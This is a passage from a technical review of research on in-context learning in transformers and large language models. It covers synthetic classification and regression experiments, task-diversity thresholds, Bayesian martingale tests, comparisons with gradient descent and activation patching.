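The test prompts always had the original covariance and means of equal weighted length, so these experiments show how well a network performs after training on mixed data, but not what it does when the test covariance is new. A network trained on four covariances could also store all four and use the prompt only to choose among them.

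The severity of the covariance change is also unclear because the figure's caption and the appendix differ. According to the caption, the three extra covariances came from the same distribution as the original, with most variances between 1 and 5. A layer that ignored the shape of the clusters entirely would then keep about 90% of the separation between classes. According to the appendix, half of the variances were 0.1 and the other half 100, so no single matrix would come close to suiting all the covariances.

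Shen and colleagues also compared three trained networks with LDA and softmax regression, which learn only from the prompt. All three networks were much more accurate than LDA on short prompts, and LDA caught up as prompts got longer. In one of the three, a one-layer linear network, they trained all the weights, so the good results don't depend on fixing blocks of the weight matrices at 0 or 1.

This result is expected if the transformers have stored the covariance. LDA has to estimate 210 numbers for the covariance in 20 dimensions, and with three classes its estimate isn't invertible until it has 23 demonstrations. The transformers had already been trained on 400,000 prompts with the same covariance. The comparison therefore measures how much that knowledge helps and gives little evidence about which method learns better from a prompt. LDA with the true covariance would be a fairer baseline,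 and the theory predicts it would roughly tie with the one-layer network.

### Sweeps over dimension, prompt length and signal

Chandrupatla and colleagues varied the conditions of Frei and Vardi's classification problem one at a time. They trained a single matrix $W$ applied to the average of $y_ix_i$, which is the predictor from the theory and not a full transformer. The input dimension ranged from 50 to 1,000, the prompt length from 5 to 80, and the number of tasks per training step from 50 to 2,000. The distance $R$ of the class means from the origin was either fixed at 6.45 or set to $0.3\sqrt d$.

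With clean labels, accuracy on new tasks reached or came close to 100% in nearly every setting. Longer prompts and larger batches mainly raised accuracy at the start of training. Frei and Vardi's theorem requires $R$ to be well above $\sqrt d$, which is about 32 in 1,000 dimensions, but a distance of 6.45 was enough in the experiments at that dimension. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) gives a theoretical reason by proving that, up to logarithmic factors, a constant distance suffices for a similar model.

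The sweep over the number of tasks doesn't test the claim that about $\sqrt d$ tasks can be enough, because each training step used a fresh batch. Even with 50 tasks per batch, 1,000 steps use 50,000 tasks.

The table compares the reported accuracies with those of the plain averaging rule, in which $W$ is the identity, for prompts of 20 demonstrations. In every row but the first, some of the query labels are wrong as well as some of the demonstration labels, which limits the attainable accuracy to 80% or 70%, depending on the row.

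| $d$ | $R$ | Wrong labels | Plain averaging (calculated) | Trained $W$ (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | none | 95% | about 95% |
| 1,500 | 8.97 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 1,500 | 1.35 | 20% | 53% | about 50% |
| 500 | 6.45 | 30% | 68% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 7.94 | 30% | 68% | 63% |
| 1,500 | 8.97 | 30% | 68% | 63% |

Twenty demonstrations don't determine the mean precisely enough to do better than the 95% in the first row, so the shortfall is not due to training. Chandrupatla and colleagues instead attribute it to difficulty in generalising to new queries.

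In the last two rows, the trained matrix does worse than the identity. Frei and Vardi left open what wrong labels during training would do. A plausible answer is that $W$ picks up noise from them. In 1,000 dimensions, $W$ has a million entries and training supplied at most one prompt per entry, compared with four per entry in 500 dimensions.

In the second row, the model also reproduced 99% of the labels in the prompt, including nearly all the wrong ones, while its accuracy on fresh queries was as high as possible. This is benign overfitting at a signal strength far below what the training theorem assumes. In the third row, where the signal is very weak, the model reproduced only 75% of the labels. Plain averaging would reproduce almost all of them, so the trained matrix was evidently not close to the identity.

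### Clustering without labels

Liu and Yang's construction uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to supplement a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Chen, Wu and Fang (2025), in *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms*, used only unlabelled data. Their 12-layer transformer reads up to 128 points from a mixture of two to five round Gaussian clouds and outputs the clouds' means and proportions. They trained it for a million steps on 64 new mixtures per step, drawing the means uniformly from a cube that runs from $-5$ to 5 in every coordinate.

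The transformer was compared with EM and with a spectral method, which recovers the means from averages of products of the coordinates. With two clouds, all three methods had almost no error. With more clouds, the transformer did better than EM, which often got stuck in a poor solution because its result depends on its starting guess. The spectral method did about as well as the transformer, but it can't handle more clouds than there are dimensions. In two dimensions, the transformer could still estimate five clouds, with a smaller error than EM.

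Chen and colleagues also prove that suitable weights would let a transformer approximate EM. The experiment is poor evidence that training finds such weights, because a network that ran ordinary EM from a random start would get stuck where EM does. The trained network's weights can also store where the means usually lie, which gives it an advantage over EM, but this can't fully explain its lower error. When Chen and colleagues moved the test means by random amounts with a standard deviation of up to 10, which puts many of them outside the training cube, the network's error grew but stayed below EM's for three or more clouds.

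One variant dropped the assumption that the covariance is known. Each mixture had its own spread along each coordinate, drawn at random between 0.31 and 1.31, and the network had to estimate these spreads too. It again outperformed EM in the harder cases. Because the covariance was new in each prompt, the network could not have memorized it during training and must have estimated it from the data in the prompt. The clusters were still aligned with the coordinate axes, so the network had fewer numbers to estimate than for a general covariance.

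### The number of training tasks

A network trained on only a few distinct tasks could memorise them. For linear regression, the Bayes-optimal predictor for that training distribution memorises the tasks. It compares the prompt with each one and averages them, giving most weight to those that fit best. It fails badly on a new task because no training task is close in high dimensions. Among 1,000 random weight vectors in 100 dimensions, the one most similar to a new vector typically accounts for only a tenth of its squared length.

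Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that transformers behave like this memoriser when trained on few tasks and like ridge regression when trained on many. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) set out to explain the switch with a one-layer linear model in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. They let the prompt length and the number $B$ of distinct tasks grow in proportion to $d$, and the number $T$ of training prompts in proportion to $d^2$. To measure memorisation, they subtract the model's error on its training tasks from its error on new ones.

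In the limit of many very long prompts, this difference shrinks in proportion to $1-B/d$ and vanishes at $B=d$. In 100 dimensions, the 1,000 tasks that are useless to the memoriser are enough for the linear layer, which needs only enough tasks to cover every direction. Takanami and colleagues later found that the threshold is $B=r$ for tasks in an $r$-dimensional subspace.

The theory also predicts that more training prompts can make the model worse. For long prompts, unlimited tasks and label noise of variance $\rho$, the squared error in units of the signal variance is

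$$1-\tau+\frac{\rho}{1-\tau}\quad(\tau<1),\qquad \frac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1}\quad(\tau>1),\qquad\text{where }\tau=\frac{T}{d^2}.$$

With $\rho=0.01$, the error falls from 0.52 at $\tau=0.5$ to 0.20 at $\tau=0.9$, rises to about 1 at $\tau=0.99$, and falls to 0.02 at $\tau=2$. The error peaks where the number of prompts equals the number of weights, so the model can only just fit every training label, including the noise. This fall, rise and second fall in error is called double descent.

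Lu and colleagues looked for both effects in small softmax transformers with inputs of 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap between new and old tasks again closed as $B$ approached $d$, somewhat earlier than in the linear model. Double descent appeared in every architecture, and the peak's position grew roughly as $d^2$, with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13.

The $d^2$ law is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because all of these networks had weight matrices of size $(d+1)\times(d+1)$, so their number of weights also grew like $d^2$. A language model's size doesn't change with the task. Lu and colleagues add that they trained their networks to fit a fixed set of prompts, whereas language models see most of their text only once, and that double descent is unlikely to carry over to language models.

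### When more tasks hurt

Training on more tasks helps if the test tasks resemble them. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to tasks whose weight vectors vary more in some directions than in others, and this pattern may differ at test time. In one of the paper's simulations, $d$ is 120 and prompts have 240 demonstrations. The variance of the training tasks falls steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest, where it is 120 times smaller.

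With unlimited training prompts, the best matrix multiplies each direction by $\lambda/(\lambda+0.5)$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the training tasks in that direction and the average variance is 1. The factor is 0.8 for the strongest direction and 0.03 for the weakest. On a new task that lies entirely along the strongest direction, the network leaves 24% of the label variance unexplained. Along the weakest it leaves 114%, which is worse than always predicting zero, because the network discards nearly all of the signal and still lets in noise from the other directions.

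A network that has seen almost no tasks outputs values close to zero, so adding training tasks can raise its error on test tasks in the weak directions. Letey and colleagues show this in simulations. They derive a measure of alignment between training and test tasks that predicts the error exactly in the linear model, and they report that it also predicts the error of nonlinear transformers.

### From a specialised to a general solution

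Training tasks can also be too similar even when there are many of them. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using a 10-layer transformer and noiseless regression in 10 dimensions. Each task was a weight vector of length 1, or a point on the surface of a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks from narrow bands at any distance from the pole. The cap's size is its angle from the pole, so a 90-degree cap is a hemisphere and a 180-degree cap is the whole sphere.

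For caps smaller than about 120 degrees, the network did well inside its cap and badly far outside it. For caps of about 120 degrees or more, it did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole, where it had no training tasks. With either label noise or binary labels, the switch came at about 135 degrees.

A Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution could not do this, because it assigns zero probability to tasks outside the cap. For a task near the opposite pole and a cap of 120 degrees, the closest allowed task is 55 degrees away, so the predictor's error would be about 0.85 times the label variance. The transformer's error there was close to zero. The agreement with the posterior mean that Panwar and colleagues found therefore holds for tasks like those in training, but networks can depart from it on other tasks, sometimes with lower error.

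Inside a small cap, the network beat ordinary least squares when it had fewer than 10 demonstrations. Least squares can't determine the task from so few, but the network's weights already narrowed down the possibilities. The network trained on a cap of 15 degrees was worse than least squares on long prompts. For caps above 120 degrees, the two had similar errors, though the network's error never fell exactly to zero.

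These results count against Kwon and colleagues' suggestion, based on the linear theory, that in-context learning works on unfamiliar tasks when they lie in the span of the training tasks. Even a tiny cap spans all 10 dimensions, so every test task in this experiment lies in the span, yet the networks trained on small caps still failed. A deep network can restrict itself to a region of the space, which a single linear layer cannot do because it can only stretch or shrink directions.

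Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the size of the cap the tasks came from and the number of distinct tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised, and those trained on many tasks from a small cap generalised only within that cap. The networks needed many tasks from a large cap to generalise to the whole sphere.

The number of tasks that a network needs rises with the dimension $d$, both in Lu and colleagues' theory and in earlier experiments, but the critical angle stayed near 120 degrees when Goddard and colleagues changed $d$. It also stayed there when they used two or three layers instead of ten. A cap of that size covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and 94% in ten, so the share of tasks seen in training doesn't explain the threshold. They have no theory for it yet. A sphere of linear tasks is a very regular family, and in one of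 their two nonlinear regression problems the critical angle was about 60 degrees.

### What training on the tasks leaves open

Every network in these experiments was trained directly on in-context learning, so the results can't show that a model trained to predict text learns the same procedures, even if it has the same architecture.

The thresholds are also hard to apply to trained language models. Using those of Lu and colleagues requires knowing how many distinct tasks the training data contain and how many dimensions a task has, and nobody has measured either for a corpus of web pages. Goddard and colleagues measure the similarity of two tasks by the angle between their weight vectors, but note that it is less clear how to measure similarity for more general problems. For example, there is no obvious way to define an angle between translating into French and labelling film reviews.

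Comparisons with the Bayes-optimal predictor are also hard to extend to trained language models. Panwar and colleagues chose the prior, so a mismatch would have refuted their hypothesis. A language model's prior comes from its training text and is unknown. Almost any answer it gives would be Bayes-optimal under some prior, so experimenters can test for Bayes-optimality only if they fix the prior in advance or find a prediction that holds under every plausible prior.

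## Tests of how pretrained language models behave

When the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin, every Bayesian predictor must satisfy a condition that experimenters can check without knowing the prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this condition to test language models up to GPT-4.

### What a Bayesian must predict about coin flips

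Data are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their probability. For flips of one coin, heads-heads-tails is as likely as heads-tails-heads. De Finetti proved that a predictor that treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable behaves as if it had a prior over a hidden parameter, here the coin's bias, and updated that prior on the data by Bayes' rule.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which means that, given the flips so far, the next flip and every later flip have the same probability of heads. To test this, an experimenter has the model generate more flips, adds them to the prompt, and checks whether the average prediction changes.

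A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias who has seen one head predicts heads on the next flip with probability 2/3. If the Bayesian samples that flip from this prediction, it comes up heads with probability 2/3, which raises the next prediction to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is still 2/3, because the sampled flip contains no information about the coin. A model that moved to 80% after sampling heads and 60% after sampling tails would average 73%, so its own samples would have made it more confident of heads on average. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

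### The martingale experiments

Researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a dataset, generated many continuations, and checked whether statistics of the continuations fell within the range that a Bayesian model with a vague prior produces.

The first dataset was 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. Most models stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common when they generated 100. The second dataset was 100 Gaussian numbers with mean $-1$ and variance 1, which the models continued with 50 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property, and GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian reference in other Gaussian settings. The third dataset described patients in words. Half had a symptom,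 and the disease was present in 70% of those with the symptom and 30% of the others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given 80 patients and generated 40 more, and both failed the test.

Falck and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimated bias across continuations. In a Bayesian model this spread shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of observed flips $n$. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly, and with few flips GPT-3.5 was overconfident. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came close to the Bayesian rate.

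The long continuations are weak evidence, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would do so in 22% of continuations within 25 steps and in 63% within 100. Falck and colleagues make a similar argument for keeping continuations short. The Gaussian and patient experiments are stronger evidence because their continuations were only half as long as the data.

A violation shows that the model does not treat the data as exchangeable, but the model could still be Bayesian under a richer prior. Lists of numbers on web pages often have trends or repeating patterns, and a predictor that allowed for them would correctly give different predictions for the next number and the hundredth. The experiments therefore rule out the posterior predictive for independent draws, which the small transformers of Panwar and colleagues matched almost exactly.

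### What the violations cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact Bayesian prediction is ruled out, but argue that the violations may add little to the cross-entropy loss on each next symbol. They prove that the average extra loss from reading data in one arbitrary order equals the extra loss of a predictor that averages over all orders, plus a further loss, never negative, from using only one order.

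After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss exceeded a Bayesian predictor's by 0.020 bits per flip, and the 14B version's exceeded it by 0.011 bits. With four possible symbols instead of two, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

A Bayesian who has seen 256 flips loses only about 0.003 bits compared with someone who knows the coin's bias, so these numbers matter even though they are far smaller than the one bit of a fair coin flip. By this measure, the 7B model predicts about as well after 256 flips as a Bayesian does after about 30. Part of its loss may come from the scoring, which mixes 1% of a uniform guess into the model's probabilities.

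Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a non-Bayesian rule that sets each symbol's probability to its observed frequency. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictor, especially on short prompts. But the frequency rule gives probability zero to any symbol that has not yet appeared, so it is a weak baseline on short prompts.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also found that language models updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, though often from a biased prior. Coin flips in the prompt influenced the models more than explicit statements about the coin's bias.

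In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that the updates were wrong as well. They showed 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn, to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far, towards 0% for a coin with a 25% chance of heads and towards 100% for a coin with a 75% chance.

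No single Beta distribution, the usual kind of prior for a coin, could cause the larger models to overshoot in both directions. Such a prior acts like a fixed number of imaginary flips added to the observed ones, so the prediction always lies between the prior's mean and the observed frequency.

Putting all the flips in one message also visibly changed the models' predictions, especially those of the small models, although the evidence was the same.

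A second test in BayesBench measures how well a model recognises a task separately from how well it uses that knowledge to make predictions. Each model read up to 50 film ratings from a viewer who belonged to one of four types and predicted that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predicted ratings.

### Stable answers that are wrong

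Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question repeatedly, with all earlier answers still in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Falck and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with coin flips, where short continuations mostly passed the test and long ones drifted. One difference is that Falck and colleagues gave their models 50 real observations to start from, while the models in *From Drift to Coherence* started with none.

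For Llama-3.1-8B, the settled probabilities, which Kim and colleagues suggest are the model's coherent belief, were much less accurate than an ordinary single answer. Accuracy recovered when the prompt also contained five "seed" answers that the model had given independently beforehand.

| Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
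| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Repeated answers after five seeds | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |

Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not guarantee it. The property also guarantees little about the quality of a model's answers. A model that answered once and then always copied one of its earlier answers at random would satisfy it exactly, even if the first answer was a blind guess.

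Chlon, Samanta, Kim and their colleagues all tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, and not the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Demonstrations compared with gradient descent

The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent has two versions. In the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues, a transformer's layers run gradient descent on a small linear model encoded in its activations. Dai and colleagues (2023) made the bolder claim that demonstrations change a language model's output much as fine-tuning its own weights by gradient descent would.

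Shen, Mishra and Khashabi tested this on LLaMA-7B (2023) with four datasets of labelled text: AGNews (news topics), SST-2 (film reviews), and CB and RTE (whether one statement follows from another). They gave the model one to eight demonstrations in the prompt, then compared this with fine-tuning a copy on the same demonstrations and giving it only the query. In some runs they changed only the value matrix of a single layer, because von Oswald's construction keeps its small linear model there.

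The comparison of outputs used three measures. Accuracy counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. Token overlap was the share of the ten most likely tokens that two outputs had in common. The third measure was similar to token overlap but gave more weight to likelier tokens.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three. Predictions from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders agreed with each other more than either set agreed with those of a fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning on eight demonstrations gave 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST-2. Fine-tuning needed 512 demonstrations to reach 69% and 75%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer.

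The comparison puts gradient descent at a disadvantage. The researchers trained each copy for 200 passes over at most eight examples and acknowledge that this overfits, whereas the theories describe one or a few small steps. They also found that copies fine-tuned with different step sizes and training times usually had little overlap, so prompting could match one fine-tuning run and still differ from most others.

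The effect of order is stronger evidence. Across ten orders of the same eight demonstrations, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied more than those of fine-tuned copies. This held for both full-batch gradient descent, whose result does not depend on order, and two common variants that process examples in sequence.

### Objections to hand-built weights

Shen and colleagues also compared von Oswald's construction with LLaMA's actual weights. For inputs and labels of 4,096 entries each, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices must be zero. LLaMA's key and query matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

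This objection is weaker than it sounds because the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. If the network stored inputs and labels in rotated directions instead of separate blocks of entries, the same computation would use dense matrices. The rank of a matrix would be a better test, since rotation does not change it.

Another objection is that the construction contains the step-size factor $\eta/N$, so the model's weights would have to change with the number of demonstrations $N$. Softmax attention could avoid this because its attention weights sum to one, so it computes an average for any prompt length.

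Their remaining objection is that a proof about one special setting of the weights cannot explain in-context learning in general, because GPT-J's in-context accuracy on AGNews stayed nearly constant during part of training while its weights kept changing.

### Untrained networks as a control

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues, using the same 1.3-billion-parameter language model. Dai and colleagues had measured how demonstrations and fine-tuning change the output of each attention layer, and reported that the two changes point in similar directions.

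Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in the measure, which rescaled all vectors to length one before subtracting the original output $z$. This leaves a multiple of $-z$ in each difference, so two independent random changes, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$, get a similarity of 0.25 instead of zero. They corrected the measure and added a control that the original study lacked, the same network before training. An untrained network cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows has another cause.

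On five datasets, the average similarity of the changes in layer outputs was 0.09 for both the trained and untrained networks. For the changes in attention scores, it was 0.22 in the trained network and 0.15 in the untrained one, so a small part of that similarity may come from training.

They also noticed that in fine-tuning, the gradient for an early layer depends on all later layers, whereas when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on earlier ones. They designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from that. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for layer outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores, though both remain low.

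These results count against the bolder claim. Theorists who study gradient descent on a small linear model inside the activations can reply that their claim is different, and Deutch and colleagues agree that the two claims should be distinguished. Shen and colleagues tested the narrower claim only by tuning single layers, and could not search every part of the network where a small model might be. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

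### Regression with numbers in the prompt

Numerical regression is closer to the problems theorists study. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, tables of numbers as text and asked for the next output. The researchers compared the models with standard regression methods at default settings.

In one task the label depended on one of three inputs, and the prompt had 50 demonstrations. The table gives mean absolute errors over 100 repetitions.

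| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Labels are typically about 40 in magnitude, so GPT-4 was off by roughly 6% and Claude 3 by less than 1%. Linear regression's error probably comes almost entirely from rounding. The researchers rounded inputs to two decimals, and with an average weight of 50 this alone causes an error of about 0.125. Claude 3 was therefore close to the best possible result.

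Claude 3 also beat gradient boosting and nearest-neighbour regression on five nonlinear tasks. Nearest-neighbour regression averages the labels of the closest demonstrations, much like the kernel regression in the manifold proofs. When the function was a line with oscillations added, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The language models struggled when a randomly initialised neural network had produced the labels.

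A one-layer linear transformer could not follow an oscillating curve, so if the pretrained language models run regression internally, they must use richer features than the raw numbers. The models' own explanations are little help in identifying their method, because the method a model described sometimes did not match the number it gave.

Vacareanu and colleagues also studied how the total error grows as the prompt gets longer. The total grows like $\sqrt M$ if the error per prediction falls like $1/\sqrt M$, like $\log M$ if it falls like $1/M$, and linearly if it does not fall. They fitted all three curves on each task. For Claude 3 Opus, the logarithm was the best fit on three of seven tasks, the square root on three and the straight line on one. For the small Mistral 7B, the straight line was the best fit on six.

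This suggests that stronger models use extra demonstrations better, but it does not measure a rate. The logarithm also fit best for linear regression on the linear tasks, but all three fits were poor because the error should drop to the rounding level after a few examples and stay there.

Chlon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's regression predictions with a Bayesian reference. They gave the model a raw sequence of inputs and labels and read off its probabilities for the next digit. With one input variable, the correlation between the model's average prediction and the Bayesian one rose from 0.935 with 25 demonstrations to 0.988 with 100, and the extra loss fell from 0.39 to 0.13 bits. With two input variables, the extra loss was still 0.32 bits after 100 demonstrations.

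### Estimating a distribution

*Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) studies how language models estimate a distribution from samples in the prompt. The classical method, kernel density estimation, puts a small bump on every sample and adds the bumps together. As the prompt grows, the models' estimates follow similar low-dimensional paths, which differ from those of histograms and Gaussian kernel estimators. The estimates are strongly biased towards Gaussian shapes. A kernel estimator with only two adjustable numbers, the shape and width of the bumps, closely reproduces the paths.

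Here "low-dimensional" describes the model's outputs, whereas elsewhere it describes tasks, inputs or activations. Because the fit concerns only outputs, it does not show that the network places bumps on samples. But it does give a testable prediction for Gaussian mixtures, which is that with few samples, a broad Gaussian-like estimate would blur two nearby clouds into one.

### Unlabelled inputs in the prompt

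Liu and Yang proved that unlabelled inputs can improve a transformer's labels through a chain of thought that works like expectation-maximisation. Unlabelled inputs might help a language model either by showing where the classes lie, as in the theory, or simply by indicating what kind of problem the prompt contains.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) cites a 2024 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that prompts with many example problems and no solutions can improve performance substantially. The paper favours the explanation that a sheet of maths problems may cue skills learned in training, so solutions would be strictly necessary only for truly new tasks.

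*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) tests GPT-4o with a method that labels a set of inputs jointly instead of one at a time. The method scored 3 percentage points higher than answering each question separately with chain of thought on ImageNet (classifying photographs), 2 points higher on MMMU and 1 point higher on MMMU-Pro (exam questions with pictures). ImageNet accuracy was 79.5% with the true labels in the prompt and 79.0% without them. The labels probably added so little because GPT-4o already knew what the ImageNet classes look like. A task of that kind provides little evidence about estimating unknown class means.

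Other methods have the model label unlabelled inputs itself, then add them to the prompt as demonstrations. *MAPLE* (2025) selects the unlabelled examples that are likely to have the most influence, and *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025) starts from a few true labels and studies prompts with many examples. The procedure resembles one round of expectation-maximisation with hard labels. But the first labels depend on everything the model learned in training, whereas Liu and Yang's network can use only the labelled inputs and the shape of the clouds.

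Chen, Pan and Tsang (2026), in *Semantic Homogeneity As Demonstration*, ask whether language models can benefit from a prompt without labelled pairs, and propose using batches of similar inputs instead. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) shows that pretrained models can group unlabelled inputs by following a written instruction, without examples. The theory depends on this ability, because the network can improve its estimates of the means only if it can tell the clouds apart. Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning*, find that transformers can use unlabelled points to build a better representation of the inputs, which helps most when there are few labels.

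A sharper test of Liu and Yang's prediction would use a made-up classification rule, so that knowledge from training could not help. It would keep the labelled examples fixed and add increasing numbers of unlabelled ones from the same classes. A control would add equally many unlabelled inputs from unrelated classes. If only inputs from the same classes helped, the model would be learning where the classes lie. The test needs many unlabelled inputs, because in Liu and Yang's bound 50 of them count for less than three labelled ones.

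### How the ability forms during pretraining

A language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tracked this process with a task in which copying and following the rules give different answers.

Each prompt defines word endings for a made-up language, for example "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives a demonstration in which "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the model has to translate "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the most similar demonstration answers "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so memorising them doesn't help.

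Of 17 pretrained models, six mostly preferred the copied answer, eight mostly preferred the correct one, and three showed no clear preference. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion followed the rules.

Yang and colleagues had checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from throughout training. They blocked the model's attention to single words in the prompt to see which ones controlled the answer.

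| Pretraining text | Change in OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|
| 336 to 630 billion tokens | The requested value ("many") starts to matter more than the ending in the closest example |
| about 1.5 trillion | The model picks the right form from four options more often than chance |
| about 3.6 trillion | The model writes the right form without options |

The model was therefore using the right part of the prompt long before its accuracy improved. When Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, the two changes happened together, or accuracy rose first. They conclude that the order comes from pretraining, not the task. Theories of how small networks learn in context, such as Kwon and colleagues' account of plateaus, describe training directly on a task, so the stages they predict need not appear in a language model.

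Of the sixteen released training series examined, eleven never reached the accuracy threshold, and only two of the other five met every criterion for the order.

Further training mainly helped with the kinds of task it included. Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of SmolLM2-1.7B's continued pretraining text with synthetic documents that define word endings, followed by questions about them. After 50 million tokens, the model's preference for the copied answer had dropped from 82% to almost zero. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on exercises that define a label or rule, followed by a question about it. This raised accuracy by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three new datasets where made-up symbols replaced the class names, but did not help on the word-endings task. Goddard and colleagues similarly found that small transformers did well only on tasks close to their training tasks,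 unless the training tasks were varied enough.

### What longer contexts leave in the weights

In the Gaussian theories, the weights store what all tasks share and the prompt supplies the rest. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that this division also depends on how much useful information the context holds during training. If the answer is often in the context, a model can lower its loss by reading it there, so training pushes it less to store the answer in its weights.

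In one study, researchers pretrained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, varying only the context length, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. When the models were tested without demonstrations, their accuracy on language understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked at a training context of about 2,048 tokens. Their error in predicting ordinary text was lowest at about 8,192. Beyond those lengths, performance got worse at all four model sizes. When the researchers kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, both the gain and the loss disappeared.

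In a second experiment they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents in each prompt. The more of those documents came from the question's field, the better the model did at test time with supporting documents, and the worse it did with none or with misleading ones.

Their theoretical argument is that a model with a long context can always ignore the extra text, so the minimum information its weights must store to reach a given error cannot increase with context length. This shows that a model may store less, but not that training will make it do so.

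The linear theory contains a version of the same trade-off. The one-layer network of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett shrinks its predictions by a factor that depends on the length of its training prompts. In noiseless regression in 20 dimensions with identity input covariance, a network trained on prompts of 10 demonstrations has 68% of the squared error of always predicting zero when tested on prompts of 10. A network trained on prompts of 1,000 has 201% on the same test prompts. On test prompts of 1,000, the figures are 46% for the first network and 2% for the second.

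## Measurements and interventions inside pretrained language models

Researchers with access to a model's weights can change its activations as it runs and check whether its answer changes. This lets them look directly for where the model stores the task it has inferred from a prompt, which is hard to tell from its answers alone.

### Activation patching

The usual method is activation patching, which compares two runs of a model. Suppose a clean prompt pairs twelve countries with their capitals and ends with Kenya, and the model answers "Nairobi". A corrupted prompt keeps the query but shuffles the capitals among the countries, so the demonstrations follow no rule and the model is wrong more often. The experimenter saves the activation vector at one token and one layer of the clean run, inserts it at the same place in the corrupted run, and runs the remaining layers. If the model now answers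 "Nairobi", the vector contained information that the later layers use.

The recovery rate is the share of the lost accuracy that the patch restores, measured over many queries. If accuracy is 66% on clean prompts, 40% on corrupted ones and 53% after patching, the recovery rate is 50%.

The patch can also be partial. If the matrix $P$ projects onto a subspace, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corrupted}}),$$

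which matches the clean run inside the subspace and the corrupted run outside it. Replacing $P$ with $I-P$ patches the complement, which is everything else.

### A small subspace in Llama-3-8B

Tang and colleagues hypothesized from their regression analysis that a small number of activation directions carry most of what a language model infers about the task. They tested this hypothesis with partial patches.

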